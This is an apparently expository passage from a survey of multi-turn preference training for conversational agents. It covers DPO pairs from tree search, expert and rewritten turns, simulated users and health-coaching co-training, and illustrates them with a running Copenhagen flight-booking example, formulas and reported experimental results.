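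Developers have dealt with this by controlling the environment. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) reports 1,150 preference pairs from tool environments that the developers can restore to a saved state. The agent continues to the end from both versions of a turn, and the outcomes determine which version is better, but only the turns that differ enter the loss. This gives DPO the fair comparison at a shared history that it needs from tree search, without requiring a full tree. Developers can also search inside a learned model that predicts how the environment will respond, an approach that *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) lists among current methods for web agents. The model's predictions are easy to rewind, but its errors carry over into the labels. Dialogue trees need a simulated user because a real person can't be returned to an earlier turn.

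### Uneven visits and overlapping evidence

The selection rule is designed to find a good course of action, so it soon stops visiting candidates that do poorly. As a result, the rejected side of a pair often has the less reliable value. Visits also drop quickly with depth. With 30 rollouts and five candidates at each node, a candidate for the first turn gets six visits on average and a candidate for the second turn gets 1.2. Because the search concentrates its visits, some later turns get more than that, but many get none. To get trustworthy pairs from late in a conversation, a developer has to start new searches there or run extra rollouts on both siblings after the search has finished.

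The averages also mix rollouts from different stages of the search. Early rollouts through a turn may continue badly, while later ones follow better continuations the search has since found. The estimate therefore falls between the turn's value under the current model and its value under the best continuations the search could find. A turn with many visits benefits more from this than a sibling with few, which widens the gap in favour of whichever candidate did well at first.

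Pairs from the same tree also share evidence. Four candidates at a node give six possible pairs but only four estimated values, so one wrong estimate can make the labels of three pairs wrong. Each rollout also contributes to the estimated value of every turn on its path, so a lucky reply near the end of a conversation can change the labels at several earlier turns.

Standard survey statistics give an idea of the loss. If a tree yields $m$ pairs and the errors in their labels have an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

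$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent pairs. Twenty pairs with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about three. The results for Tree-GRPO are consistent with this. Six runs from a single tree gave an average score of 33.6, while six runs from two trees gave 36.8 at only slightly higher cost. Li and colleagues limit each tree to five pairs and leave the effect of so many repeated prefixes as an open question. Any held-out test of the pairs should also split the data by task, because a random split would put siblings from the same tree on both sides and make the labels look more predictable than they are.

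## Expert and rewritten turns as the chosen side

A tree search can only compare turns that the model produces. If the assistant in the Copenhagen booking asks for the travel day 2% of the time, four sampled candidates for turn 3 will include that question only 8% of the time. More rollouts won't help, since they only make the scores of the existing candidates more precise. Developers can instead have a person or a stronger model write a chosen turn that asks for the day, or have an editor correct the model's own turn. The chosen side is then off-policy, while the rejected side is usually still the model's own.

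| Source of the chosen side | What both sides share | In the booking |
|---|---|---|
| A full expert conversation | The opening message | An expert asks for day, luggage and budget at once and books the ticket |
| An expert turn after the model's own history | Everything before that turn, including the model's earlier mistakes | An expert takes over after turn 2 and writes turn 3 |
| A rewrite of the model's turn | The same history and often much of the wording | An editor turns the Friday search into a question about the day |

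A full expert conversation has its own history from turn 2 onwards, so most of its turns respond to situations the model never reached. An inserted or rewritten turn follows a history the model produced, so it trains the model for a situation the model does reach.

### Expert runs against the agent's failures

In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues used full expert runs. Their 2024 method, exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO), works in rounds:

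1. Fine-tune the model on expert runs, a step known as behavioral cloning.
2. Let the cloned agent attempt every training task once.
3. Compare its reward with the expert's on the same task and drop the pair if they are equal. Otherwise the run with the higher reward becomes the chosen side, which is the agent's run if it beat the expert.
4. Train with DPO on these whole-conversation pairs, with the agent from the start of the round as the reference model.
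5. Go back to step 2 with the new agent.

For WebShop, the "expert" was a mix of a few human runs and the GPT-4 runs that earned a reward above 0.7. For ScienceWorld, a search algorithm supplied the actions and GPT-4 wrote a line of reasoning for each.

The table gives average rewards out of 100 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new tasks | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, new tasks |
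|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Cloning, best of ten attempts | 63.8 | 70.2 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| Cloning plus the agent's own successes | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| Cloning, then PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| Cloning, then ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

The largest gain was 12 points, on new ScienceWorld tasks, but ScienceWorld scores include credit for subgoals. The share of new tasks the agent completed rose less, from 73.5% to 78.2%.

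On WebShop and ScienceWorld, the agent improved for two rounds and then got worse. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and after the second the agent was worse than the cloned one. Song and colleagues blame overfitting, because every round reuses the same tasks and expert runs.

A further experiment on WebShop used no expert. The untrained Llama model, with no cloning beforehand, generated several runs per task, and runs with different rewards were paired. Preference training on these pairs lowered the score from 17.9 to 12.5. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful runs raised it to 48.4, and preference training after that added another 2.8 points. The untrained model fully completed only 7.5% of tasks, so most of its pairs probably compared one bad run with another, which gave it little information about how to do the task.

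*OffSeeker* (2026) also fine-tunes the agent first but leaves the expert out of its preference pairs. It samples several runs per research task from the fine-tuned agent and pairs each of the two best with each of the two worst, producing about 21,000 pairs.

### Why expert steps did worse than expert runs

Song and colleagues also built turn pairs. They gave the agent the expert's first $t-1$ turns, let it write turn $t$ and finish the task, and compared the final rewards. The turn from the better run became the chosen side. These are the results on WebShop:

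| Pairs | Learning rate | $\beta$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (cloned agent) | – | – | 63.1 |
| Whole runs | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | 67.4 |
| Single steps | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | 8.3 |
| Single steps | $10^{-7}$ | 0.5 | 62.8 |
| Both kinds | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | 64.3 |

As they explain, the final reward is an inaccurate measure of a single action, but the labels are also biased. Each turn gets credit for the continuation that follows it, and the agent's continuation is weaker than the expert's. Suppose the expert's run earns full reward, and the agent fails 60% of the time from this history whichever sensible turn it writes. Then 60% of attempts produce a pair in which the expert's turn wins and the rest are ties, even if the agent's turn is just as good. IPR later avoided this by having the same model finish the task from both turns.

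The score of 8.3, which is below that of the untrained model, looks more like damage from too much training than the effect of bad labels alone. Expert runs on WebShop average 4.9 turns, so step pairs could mean up to five times as many updates at the same learning rate. Many pairs may also have contained the same click with differently worded reasoning, and such near-duplicates are prone to likelihood displacement. The gentler settings prevented the damage but left the agent no better than after cloning. Since the learning rate and $\beta$ changed together, the experiment can't show which mattered. The result for both kinds of pairs together suggests that step pairs aren't always destructive at the higher rate.

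The experiment is therefore poor evidence against turn pairs in general. Song and colleagues concede that whole-run pairs treat a failed run as wrong from its first action, even though the agent may have gone wrong only in the middle. They would rather find the bad action and collect an expert's continuation from there, but their environments didn't mark bad actions. That approach would also take more expert work, because an expert would have to produce a new continuation for every failure, whereas ETO reuses one expert run per task.

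### Is the expert's side better?

The argument for an expert chosen side has three premises:

1. The expert's turns are better than the model's.
2. The model can learn to produce turns like them.
3. The contrast teaches the expert's behavior and not the expert's style.

There is good evidence that better chosen responses improve the trained model, which favors using expert turns if they really are better. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) ranked five responses to each prompt with a reward model and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairings of them. They tested each version on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that reports how often a judge prefers the model's answers to reference answers, corrected for length. Replacing a low-ranked chosen response with the best one raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5% when the rejected response was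 always the worst. Changing the rejected response while keeping the best one as the chosen side only moved the win rate between 33.6% and 36.5%.

The rejected side may matter more for agents, because their failed runs can have defects that chat responses rarely have. Shi and colleagues gained more from removing such runs than from changing the loss.

A reward model picked the good responses in these experiments, so they show the value of a response's quality, not of who wrote it. An expert's responses aren't always better. GPT-4, which wrote many of ETO's expert runs for WebShop, scored 42.9 on familiar ALFWorld tasks, where the cloned 7-billion-parameter agent scored 60.0. In *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues*, Yoon, Son and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for conversations that switch between tasks, such as bookings, and small talk. To build preference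 pairs, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare the fine-tuned model's turns with GPT-4o-mini's. Gemini consistently chose the fine-tuned model's turns on tasks, but its choices were split on small talk. Labeling GPT-4o-mini's turn as chosen every time would have reversed most of the task pairs. After the model was trained on 3,009 pairs labeled by Gemini, people preferred it to GPT-4o in 70.1% of comparisons.

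### Can the model reach it?

*P²-DPO* (2026), which trains models that take images as input, makes the strong claim that DPO can't teach a response the reference model would never write. It argues that DPO keeps the trained model close to the reference model and that the gradient vanishes for such responses.

A language model gives every token some probability, so it can in principle produce any text. However improbable the text is, both log-ratios are zero before the first update, so the gradient doesn't start out small.

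The gradient does fade early, though, when the expert's text is long and unfamiliar. If an expert conversation has 300 tokens, each about 40% less probable under the reference model than the tokens the model would generate, its log-probability is about 150 lower than that of the model's own text. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight on the pair falls to a tenth of its initial value once the margin between the summed log-ratios reaches 30. Even if the whole margin came from raising the chosen side, the expert conversation's log-probability would have risen by only a fifth of that gap.

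However, the model only needs to adopt the expert's behavior, such as asking for the day, and not the exact wording. At the theoretical optimum with $\beta=0.1$, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies a behavior's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the reference model shows the behavior 1% of the time, the optimal model shows it more than 99% of the time, but if the reference model shows it once in a million times, that rises to only about 2%.

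Experiments suggest that the answer depends on how good the model already is. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models either on pairs from an existing dataset of other models' responses or on pairs of their own responses. One preference model labeled both kinds. These are AlpacaEval 2 win rates after one round:

| Model | Before | Other models' pairs | Own pairs |
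|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

After a first round of training on other models' responses, Zephyr instead gained more from its own. A second round on its own responses raised its score to 33.3%, while a second round on other models' responses raised it only to 23.8%. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs diverse pairs and later needs high-quality ones. *InCo-DPO* (2025) similarly found that pairs from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct worked better than a model's own for Mistral-Base, which hadn't had instruction training, but worse for instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models.

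This fits ETO's results without an expert, where preference training harmed the untrained agent but helped once it had learned from its successes.

In these two comparisons, off-policy means that other models wrote both sides. *3D-Properties* (2024) tested all four combinations of on-policy and off-policy sides on mathematics problems. Training was most stable and most effective when the model being trained wrote both sides. According to the paper, ETO's combination of an off-policy chosen side and an on-policy rejected side is also common in industry.

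It is unclear which tasks the difference matters for. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that on-policy data helps mostly where answers are right or wrong, and makes little difference in open-ended tasks such as creative writing. Llama's gain on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended chat, doesn't fit this finding well. If the distinction holds, booking tasks should be closer to mathematics than to creative writing, since the ticket is either right or wrong.

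Developers can also mix the sources. When Pan and colleagues used the model's own responses as the rejected side in 10% of their pairs, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with good chosen responses, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% with poor ones.

### Behavior or style?

An expert differs from the model in more than judgment. GPT-4's turns may be longer, more polite or laid out differently, and if GPT-4 always writes the chosen side, these habits predict the label as reliably as good decisions do. Pan and colleagues derived the model that minimizes the DPO loss when the two sides are independent draws from a chosen distribution $\pi_w$ and a rejected distribution $\pi_l$:

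$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The formula treats style and substance the same way. Suppose the expert opens 30% of its turns with "Great choice!" and the model, which is also the reference model, opens 10% of its turns this way. With $\beta=1$, the optimal model matches the expert's rate of 30%. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula raises the ratio between the two rates, which is 3, to the tenth power, and the optimal model uses the phrase practically every time. Training normally stops long before this point, but it moves the model in this direction.

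Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found what looks like this problem in safety training. They built preference pairs for 10,000 prompts in several ways and trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They sent each model 100 harmful requests and counted the answers that GPT-4o gave the worst rating.

| Chosen side | Rejected side | Harmful answers, average of six models |
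|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's response | The model's own | 54% |
| Best response from a pool of 11 models, picked by a reward model | Worst from the same pool | 22% |
| Best of the model's own responses, picked by a reward model | Worst of its own | 14% |

When GPT-4o generated the chosen responses, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could tell chosen from rejected responses nearly perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned superficial cues instead of safety. All the methods scored about the same on general benchmarks.

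With the pool of 11 models, four-fifths of the gap between GPT-4o's pairs and the models' own pairs disappeared, even though the pool included GPT-4o. Any model's response in the pool could be chosen or rejected, so authorship no longer determined the label. The reward model also removed cases in which GPT-4o's answer wasn't better. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, but both suggest that the main problem was labeling by author rather than the presence of other models' text.

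It isn't clear which cues the models picked up. The researchers tried removing some from a similar set of pairs, in which the chosen responses were the ones people preferred. The harmful share was 51% before any changes, 49% with lengths matched, 60% with formatting cleaned up and 53% with relevance matched. A developer therefore can't count on matching lengths to fix expert pairs.

In the booking, the equivalent failure would be an assistant that adopts the expert's courteous tone and still searches for Friday flights.

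### What the failed side adds

Pan and colleagues also proved that DPO can come close to supervised fine-tuning. They assume that the chosen responses are a fixed set written by an expert, while the model being trained keeps generating new rejected responses. If $\beta$ is small, every pair has a weight of about one half. The rejected responses then add nothing to the gradient on average, because a model's probabilities sum to one and so the gradients of the log-probabilities of its own samples average to zero. This leaves supervised fine-tuning on the expert's responses plus a small penalty for moving away from the reference model. In their experiment, this kind of DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, and continued fine-tuning on the same chosen responses scored 35.8%. The scores on four other benchmarks differed by less than a point.

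ETO looks like the same arrangement, but it drops ties, and this changes the result. Suppose the expert always succeeds at a task, the agent succeeds with probability $p$, and success is all or nothing. Only failures then reach the rejected side, and their gradients don't average to zero. Averaged over the runs the agent might have produced, the first update moves the parameters in the direction

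$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau^{\text{expert}}) \;+\; \nabla_\theta\, p\Big]$$

where $\log\pi_\theta(\tau^{\text{expert}})$ sums the log-probabilities of the expert's turns. The first term imitates the expert, more strongly on tasks that the agent often fails. The second raises the agent's chance of success in whatever way it already succeeds, and owes nothing to the expert's style. A task that the agent never manages contributes only imitation.

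This may also explain why ETO declined after two rounds. Each round makes three more passes over the same expert runs for the tasks that the agent still fails. By then, more of those tasks are hard ones, where imitation dominates.

Results from agents suggest that a short expert contribution is safer than a long one. SDPO's agent learned less from whole continuations by GPT-4-turbo than from its own continuations, while Li and colleagues got better results with single turns by Claude than with the agent's own turns. They also checked that the agent could go on from Claude's turn to a correct answer. This tests whether the turn is better and whether the agent can use it, but it doesn't test for style.

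### Turns rewritten from feedback

A rewrite can keep the model's style if the model does the rewriting. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) use feedback from users as the instructions for rewriting. Their data comes from WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations in which about 27% of user messages are new attempts at a request that include feedback on the last answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct receives its unsatisfactory answer with the user's feedback and writes a better one. The rewrite is the chosen side and the original is the rejected side. Both follow the conversation history from before the feedback, and the loss covers only this one turn.

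Rewrites don't always improve on the original turn, so Jin and colleagues discard those that a reward model scores below it. They then filter the remaining pairs for overall quality, and they describe this filtering as essential.

The reasoning test used 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems from an existing dataset. A simulated user pointed to the faulty step, with a comment such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", but didn't correct it. Training on the rewrites raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The rejected solutions came from the dataset, not from Llama, so even here the chosen and rejected sides had different authors.

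The user's feedback can also give the rewriter information that the assistant didn't have. In the booking, a rewriter that has seen the user's objection at turn 6 would present an order for a Thursday flight, and the pair would train the assistant to guess. The rewrite would also leave the mistake at turn 3 uncorrected. Jin and colleagues reduce the guessing about lasting preferences by summarizing each user's earlier conversations and giving the model this summary in training and in use. A user who always wants statistics then doesn't have to keep asking for them, but a summary of earlier conversations wouldn't include the dinner on Thursday.

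*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li et al., 2026) collected reactions that users leave out of their messages by having 1,058 people chat with assistants and privately note what they thought of each answer. One user preparing for a trip found the assistant's checklist generic because it ignored her conference, but her next message only asked for a more structured breakdown. Such notes show which turn caused the dissatisfaction. Preference training on answers rewritten using the notes raised the win rate by 25.6%. However, leading language models had difficulty inferring the users' thoughts from the conversation, so these rewrites too may rely on information the assistant could not have known.

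A stronger model can supply the criticism instead. In *LongDPO* (Ping, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a model writes long texts section by section in a tree search. If the best candidate for a section scores poorly, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge suggests improvements and the writing model revises it. The revised section becomes the chosen side, a random sibling becomes the rejected side, and the loss covers only that section. For texts of 4,000 to 20,000 words, an 8-billion-parameter model's quality score rose from 79.2 to 85.1 with LongDPO and to 80.9 with ordinary DPO. The two methods also differ in the search and the length of the pairs, so the gain can't be attributed to the rewriting alone.

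### When the recorded reply no longer fits

These methods train only the rewritten turn, which makes sense for a recorded conversation because the later turns were responses to the original turn and may not fit the new one. Suppose an editor replaces the Friday search at turn 3 of the booking with the question "Which day would you like to fly?" The next entry in the record is still a list of three Friday flights, and at turn 4 the assistant still recommends the 14:10, although the user hasn't answered the question.

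The recorded reply $o_t$ came from $P(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)$, the distribution of replies to the original turn. After the rewritten turn $a'_t$, replies follow $P(o_t\mid h_t,a'_t)$, under which a list of flights may be extremely unlikely. The recorded outcome doesn't apply to the rewritten turn either, because the user refused an order that might never have come up in a conversation with that turn.

Leaving the stale turns in the loss trains the assistant to ask a question and then ignore the user. If both sides keep the recorded continuation, turns 4 to 6 contain the same words on each side, but they don't cancel in the loss because their histories differ. Training then makes the assistant more likely to recommend the 14:10 after an unanswered question and less likely to recommend it after a search that found it.

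The problem can also arise before anyone rewrites a turn. To avoid training Llama on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues kept only the users' messages from WildChat and used Llama to generate new assistant turns around them. The users were responding to ChatGPT's answers, so a complaint that the second paragraph was too long may now follow an answer with only one paragraph. Llama was given the surrounding messages when it generated the new turns, which should make such mismatches less common, and the quality filters may remove some of those that remain.

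If the loss covers only the rewritten turn, the pair is an ordinary turn pair and the stale continuation does no harm. The label then can't come from how the conversation turned out, because nobody has seen what happens after the new turn.

Editing only an agent's reasoning leaves the recorded replies valid, because a website responds only to the agent's actions. In *DEPO*, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini shorten the reasoning in successful runs without changing any actions, so the loss can cover the whole run. Their loss uses single runs instead of pairs and adds a bonus for short ones. On WebShop, a Llama agent's success rate rose from 47% after cloning to 50%, and it used 633 tokens per task instead of 840. But its average reward fell from 0.79 to 0.72, so its unsuccessful purchases were further from what the user wanted. This kind of edit can't repair the booking, where the action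 was wrong.

To train on the turns after a changed action, developers have to regenerate the continuation. A program or a simulated shop can run the new action. In a recorded conversation, someone else has to answer the new question because the original person is no longer there.

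## Simulated users as the source of continuations

A second language model can reply in place of the missing user. If the assistant in the Copenhagen booking asks for the travel day at turn 3, the simulated user can answer "Thursday", and the conversation continues. A developer can repeat this for any number of versions of turn 3. The labels then depend on the simulated user as well as on the assistant.

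### Setting up a simulated user

For the booking, the set-up takes five steps:

1. Write a persona, which describes who the user is and how she talks. This traveller is brisk, answers what she is asked and volunteers little.
2. Give her a hidden goal that the assistant can't see. Here it is to arrive in time for Thursday's dinner.
3. Copy the history before turn 3 into the prompts of both models. In the user model's copy, swap the roles, so that the traveller's earlier messages appear as its own.
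4. Sample a version of turn 3 from the assistant, then a reply from the user model, and let the two alternate. The sampling temperature controls how much the replies vary from run to run.
5. Stop when the user ends the conversation, when the ticket exists, or at a turn limit.

The turn limit can determine which continuation is preferred. Asking for the day adds a turn to the booking, so under a six-turn limit, every conversation in which the assistant asks would count as a failure.

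Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe a complete set-up of this kind in *PB-GRPO*. One of their personas is a 20-year-old design student whose father keeps comparing her with a successful cousin. Her hidden preference is for someone to listen without giving advice. The instructions have her give shorter answers and withdraw if the assistant offers advice, and open up if it listens. A conversation lasts at most eight rounds. The library has 128 training personas for 32 hidden preferences, with four personas of different manners and circumstances for each preference. Wang and colleagues train with GRPO, but the same users could supply continuations for DPO pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 both plays the users and scores the conversations, and nobody has compared its scores with human judgments.

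### Why two branches end differently

A preference pair should reflect the difference between the assistant's turns. But two branches can also end differently because the simulated user happened to reply more favorably in one, or because the user's persona or goal changed between branches.

The goal is especially likely to change if the instructions leave something out. If they don't mention the travel day, for example, the user model has to invent one. It may answer "Thursday" when the assistant asks but accept Friday when the assistant proposes it, which makes guessing look as good as asking. More runs won't expose the problem, because the invented goal depends on what the assistant did. Writing the day into the hidden goal prevents this, as long as the user model follows it.

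Personas matter even when both have the same goal, since an impatient user is more likely to walk out of any conversation. Let $v_p$ be the variance in final scores from one persona to another and $v_r$ the variance due to the luck of the replies. If each side of a pair has its own persona and averages $K$ continuations, the difference between the two averages has variance

$$2\Big(v_p + \frac{v_r}{K}\Big)$$

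Using the same persona on both sides removes $v_p$ if the persona affects both sides equally. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.15 for personas and 0.3 for replies. With separate personas and one continuation per side, the difference between the sides has a standard deviation of 0.47. Averaging nine continuations per side, all with that side's persona, lowers it to 0.25, and sharing the persona as well lowers it to 0.14. Nine continuations require nine times as much generation, but sharing the persona requires no extra generation.

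Fixing the goal creates a different problem, because the comparison then holds only for users with that goal, as with the lucky Thursday guess in the search tree. Suppose that 70% of the travellers who could have written this history want to fly on Friday and 30% on Thursday. Asking which day they want leads to a ticket 80% of the time for both groups. Searching for Friday flights without asking succeeds 90% of the time for the first group and 10% for the second. Across all travellers, asking succeeds more often, by 80% to 66%. But if the simulated traveller always wants Friday, guessing Friday wins by ten percentage points, and running more continuations doesn't correct this.

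The remedy is to draw several goals that fit the history and try each of them on both sides. With $M$ goals and $K$ continuations per goal on each side, the estimated lead has variance

$$\frac{1}{M}\Big(v_d + \frac{2v_r}{K}\Big)$$

where $v_d$ is the variance of the true lead from one goal to another and $v_r$ is now the average for the two sides. In this example $v_d$ is 0.134 and $v_r$ is 0.125. Twelve continuations with a single goal give a standard error of 0.39. Twelve goals with one continuation each give 0.18 for the same amount of generation. Even that is more than the true lead of 0.14, and it takes about 100 goals to bring the standard error down to 0.06.

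Setting the user model's temperature to zero removes the reply-noise term with less compute, because the model gives practically the same reply every time. However, repeated continuations then add no information, and the assistant trains for only one of the many replies a person might give.

Developers can also control what the simulated user does at each turn. In *Intent Speaks Louder*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write a user message of a requested kind. The six kinds are starting a new task, changing the current one, supplying information, correcting the assistant, setting a tone or role, and accepting. The model wrote the requested kind 86.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for GPT-4o given the same instruction. The comparison somewhat favours the trained model, because the classifier that judged the messages also supplied the reward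 used to train it.

Requiring the simulated user to give the same kind of reply in both branches suits branches that differ only in wording. If one branch asks which day the user wants to fly and the other recommends a Friday flight, a real user would supply information in the first and accept or object in the second. Requiring the same kind of reply here would remove part of the effect the pair is supposed to measure.

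### A coach and a client trained against each other

*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (May 2026) makes the most elaborate use of simulated users in dialogue trees. It concerns motivational interviewing, in which a coach draws out a client's own reasons for changing a habit instead of giving advice. The researchers trained the simulated client as well as the coach, so that the client would keep finding situations the coach handled badly.

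The coach and client both began as the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, each with its own adapter, a small set of additional trainable weights. The researchers first fine-tuned both on 3,000 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini. Each client has a detailed persona with health conditions, goals and obstacles, and is instructed to reveal these only when the coach asks.

Each tree covers eight coach turns with one persona. The first three exchanges don't branch. At turn 4, the coach writes three candidate messages and the client writes three replies to each, which makes nine branches. Each branch continues through turn 5 and splits the same way at turn 6, giving 81 conversations that run to turn 8. In the experiments, the branch points were always at turns 4 and 6, although the paper describes them as spread over early and late turns.

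Unlike Monte Carlo tree search, this design gives sibling candidates equal numbers of rollouts. Each candidate at turn 4 leads to 27 of the 81 conversations, and each candidate at turn 6 leads to three, so no candidate looks better merely because the search explored it more. Averaging over the three client replies to each candidate also reduces the effect of luck on the comparison.

GPT-5.4-mini judges every coach turn. It first classifies the client's state, for example as ambivalent or emotional, and then labels each sentence of the coach's message by its function. Finally, it gives scores from 1 to 5 for encouraging talk of change, handling reluctance, and empathy. The value of a message $n$ on each dimension $d$ is

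$$Q_d(n) = r_d(n) + \gamma\,\frac{1}{|C(n)|}\sum_{n'\in C(n)} Q_d(n')$$

where $r_d(n)$ is the judge's score, $C(n)$ is the set of messages that follow directly, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. Client messages have no score of their own. Read literally, the formula discounts once at the coach's message and again at the client's, so the coach's next turn counts for only a quarter as much as the current one. About three-quarters of a candidate's weight is then on its own score, and the large tree behind it has limited influence.

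Two candidates form a pair if one is at least as good on all three dimensions and better on at least one. The loss covers only that turn. The client trains on the reverse preference, so among several replies to the same coach message, the chosen one leads to worse coaching. The coach's reference model is the coach from the previous round, while the client's is always the original fine-tuned client, which limits how far the client can drift.

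Each of the 13 rounds used three trees and produced about 50 to 70 coach pairs, out of a possible 90. Each round's three trees contain 612 coach turns for the judge to score, so each pair requires roughly ten judgments.

The researchers tested the coach from round 12 with 20 new personas and four test clients. One was the trained client from round 8, which was the hardest for an untrained coach. The other three were versions of GPT-5.4-mini that acted emotional, resistant or ambivalent.

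| Coach | Score with the round-8 client | Average score with four clients | Sentences that violate the coaching method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with an evolving client | 4.25 | 4.24 | 0.33% |
| GPT-5.5, given the scoring rubric | 3.33 | 3.99 | 12.54% |
| GPT-5.5, given the same prompt as the trained coach | 3.28 | 3.73 | 11.62% |
| Trained with a frozen client | 3.10 | – | – |
| Fine-tuned only | 2.57 | 2.77 | 25.45% |

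The lead over GPT-5.5 with the rubric comes almost entirely from the round-8 client, where it was 0.92 points. The lead was only 0.07 with the emotional client and 0.09 with the resistant one, and GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead with the ambivalent one. The comparison with a frozen client has a similar bias. The coach trained with a frozen client had mostly stopped improving by round 5, but it was tested against a client from the other training run, which it had never encountered. Violations stayed below 1% with all four clients, which is better evidence of general improvement.

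One trained practitioner ranked 80 of the pairs without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with the judge on 62. Agreement fell from 18 of 20 pairs in round 3 to 13 in round 9, then rose to 15 in round 12. The researchers think the judge's task gets harder as the coach improves, because the candidates become more alike. The 80 pairs had the largest score differences in their rounds, so agreement on ordinary pairs may be lower.

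### Simulating what follows a question

Simulated users can also extend a small set of recorded conversations. *Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun et al., 2024) describes action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), which teaches a model when to ask a question and when to answer. Each example starts as a pair of single-turn responses. The chosen response is the recorded one, and the rejected response is generated by Gemini Ultra to take the opposite action.

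During training, the model writes its own response to the same history. If it takes the wrong action, its response becomes the new rejected side. If it correctly asks a question, a simulated user replies, and the two continue until the model gives an answer. The method then compares that answer with the recorded one, and the continuation replaces the chosen side if it is good or the rejected side if it is bad. In the booking example, asking for the day would become the chosen side only if the assistant then used the reply correctly.

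Chen and colleagues tested the parts of ACT on questions about financial tables, using 50 training conversations and a 7-billion-parameter model. Both columns show F1 scores out of 100. The first measures how well the model chooses between asking a clarifying question and answering, and the second measures the accuracy of its answers after it has asked one.

| Training | Asking or answering | Answers after a question |
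|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| The initial pairs only | 74.8 | 40.5 |
| With the model's own responses | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| With simulated continuations as well | 82.2 | 57.2 |

The simulation hardly changed how well the model chose between asking and answering, but it clearly improved how the model used the reply. Without simulation, the model learned more about asking appropriately than about using the answer. A turn pair at turn 3 of the booking has the same weakness. Training and testing used the same user simulator, so the gain could be smaller with real users.

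In ACT, the rejected side of a pair can be a failed continuation of several turns while the chosen side is a single recorded turn. This imbalance made SDPO's training collapse, but ACT trained well, possibly because the continuation succeeded in other pairs, which put the extra turns on the chosen side.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

Simulated users tend to cooperate too much. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) compared them with real users of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by the company that employs most of the researchers. Models that were only prompted to play a user were unrealistically compliant, and the chatbot made far fewer visible mistakes with them than with real people. On MultiWOZ, a set of conversations about bookings and travel information, a prompted Llama model playing the user completed 99.1% of its conversations. The test software counted these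 as successes without checking the chatbot's statements against the database.

A user like this would probably accept the Friday flight. In a preference pair, the branch where the assistant guesses would then do as well as the one where it asks, or better, because it is shorter.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o wasn't told what kind of message to write, it wrote the same kind as the real user only 51% of the time. Some of the messages that didn't match were surely plausible too, since a person can continue a conversation in several ways. But GPT-4o's F1 score was 0.32 when all six kinds counted equally, so it did much worse on the rarer ones. The researchers give the example of a simulated user who accepts an answer that violates a stated requirement, where a real user would object.

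Simulated users also seem to be verbose. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, prompted models used a wider range of words per session than real users but repeated words more often, as one would expect if they wrote more. Long messages can make an assistant's task too easy by supplying details it should have asked for. A simulated user may also reveal its hidden goal in its first message, and the health-coaching researchers told their simulated client not to volunteer its background. If the traveller mentions her Thursday dinner in her first message, the assistant gains nothing by asking for the day, and the branches can't show why asking matters.

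### Training the simulated user

Zhu and colleagues train better simulators with DPO on branches from a shared history, this time with the user's messages as the turns in each pair. They first fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on up to 160,000 real sessions. A second model, the discriminator, learns to tell real sessions from simulated ones and estimates after each user message the probability $p_t$ that the session is real. The reward for a message is the change in log-odds:

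$$r_t = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - \log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}$$

If a message lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.3, its reward is −1.25. For the two messages with the lowest rewards, the simulator writes eight alternatives from the same history. The alternative with the highest reward becomes the chosen message. The method keeps a pair only if the chosen message makes the session look more real and the rejected one makes it look less real. After each round of DPO, a new discriminator trains on the improved simulator's sessions.

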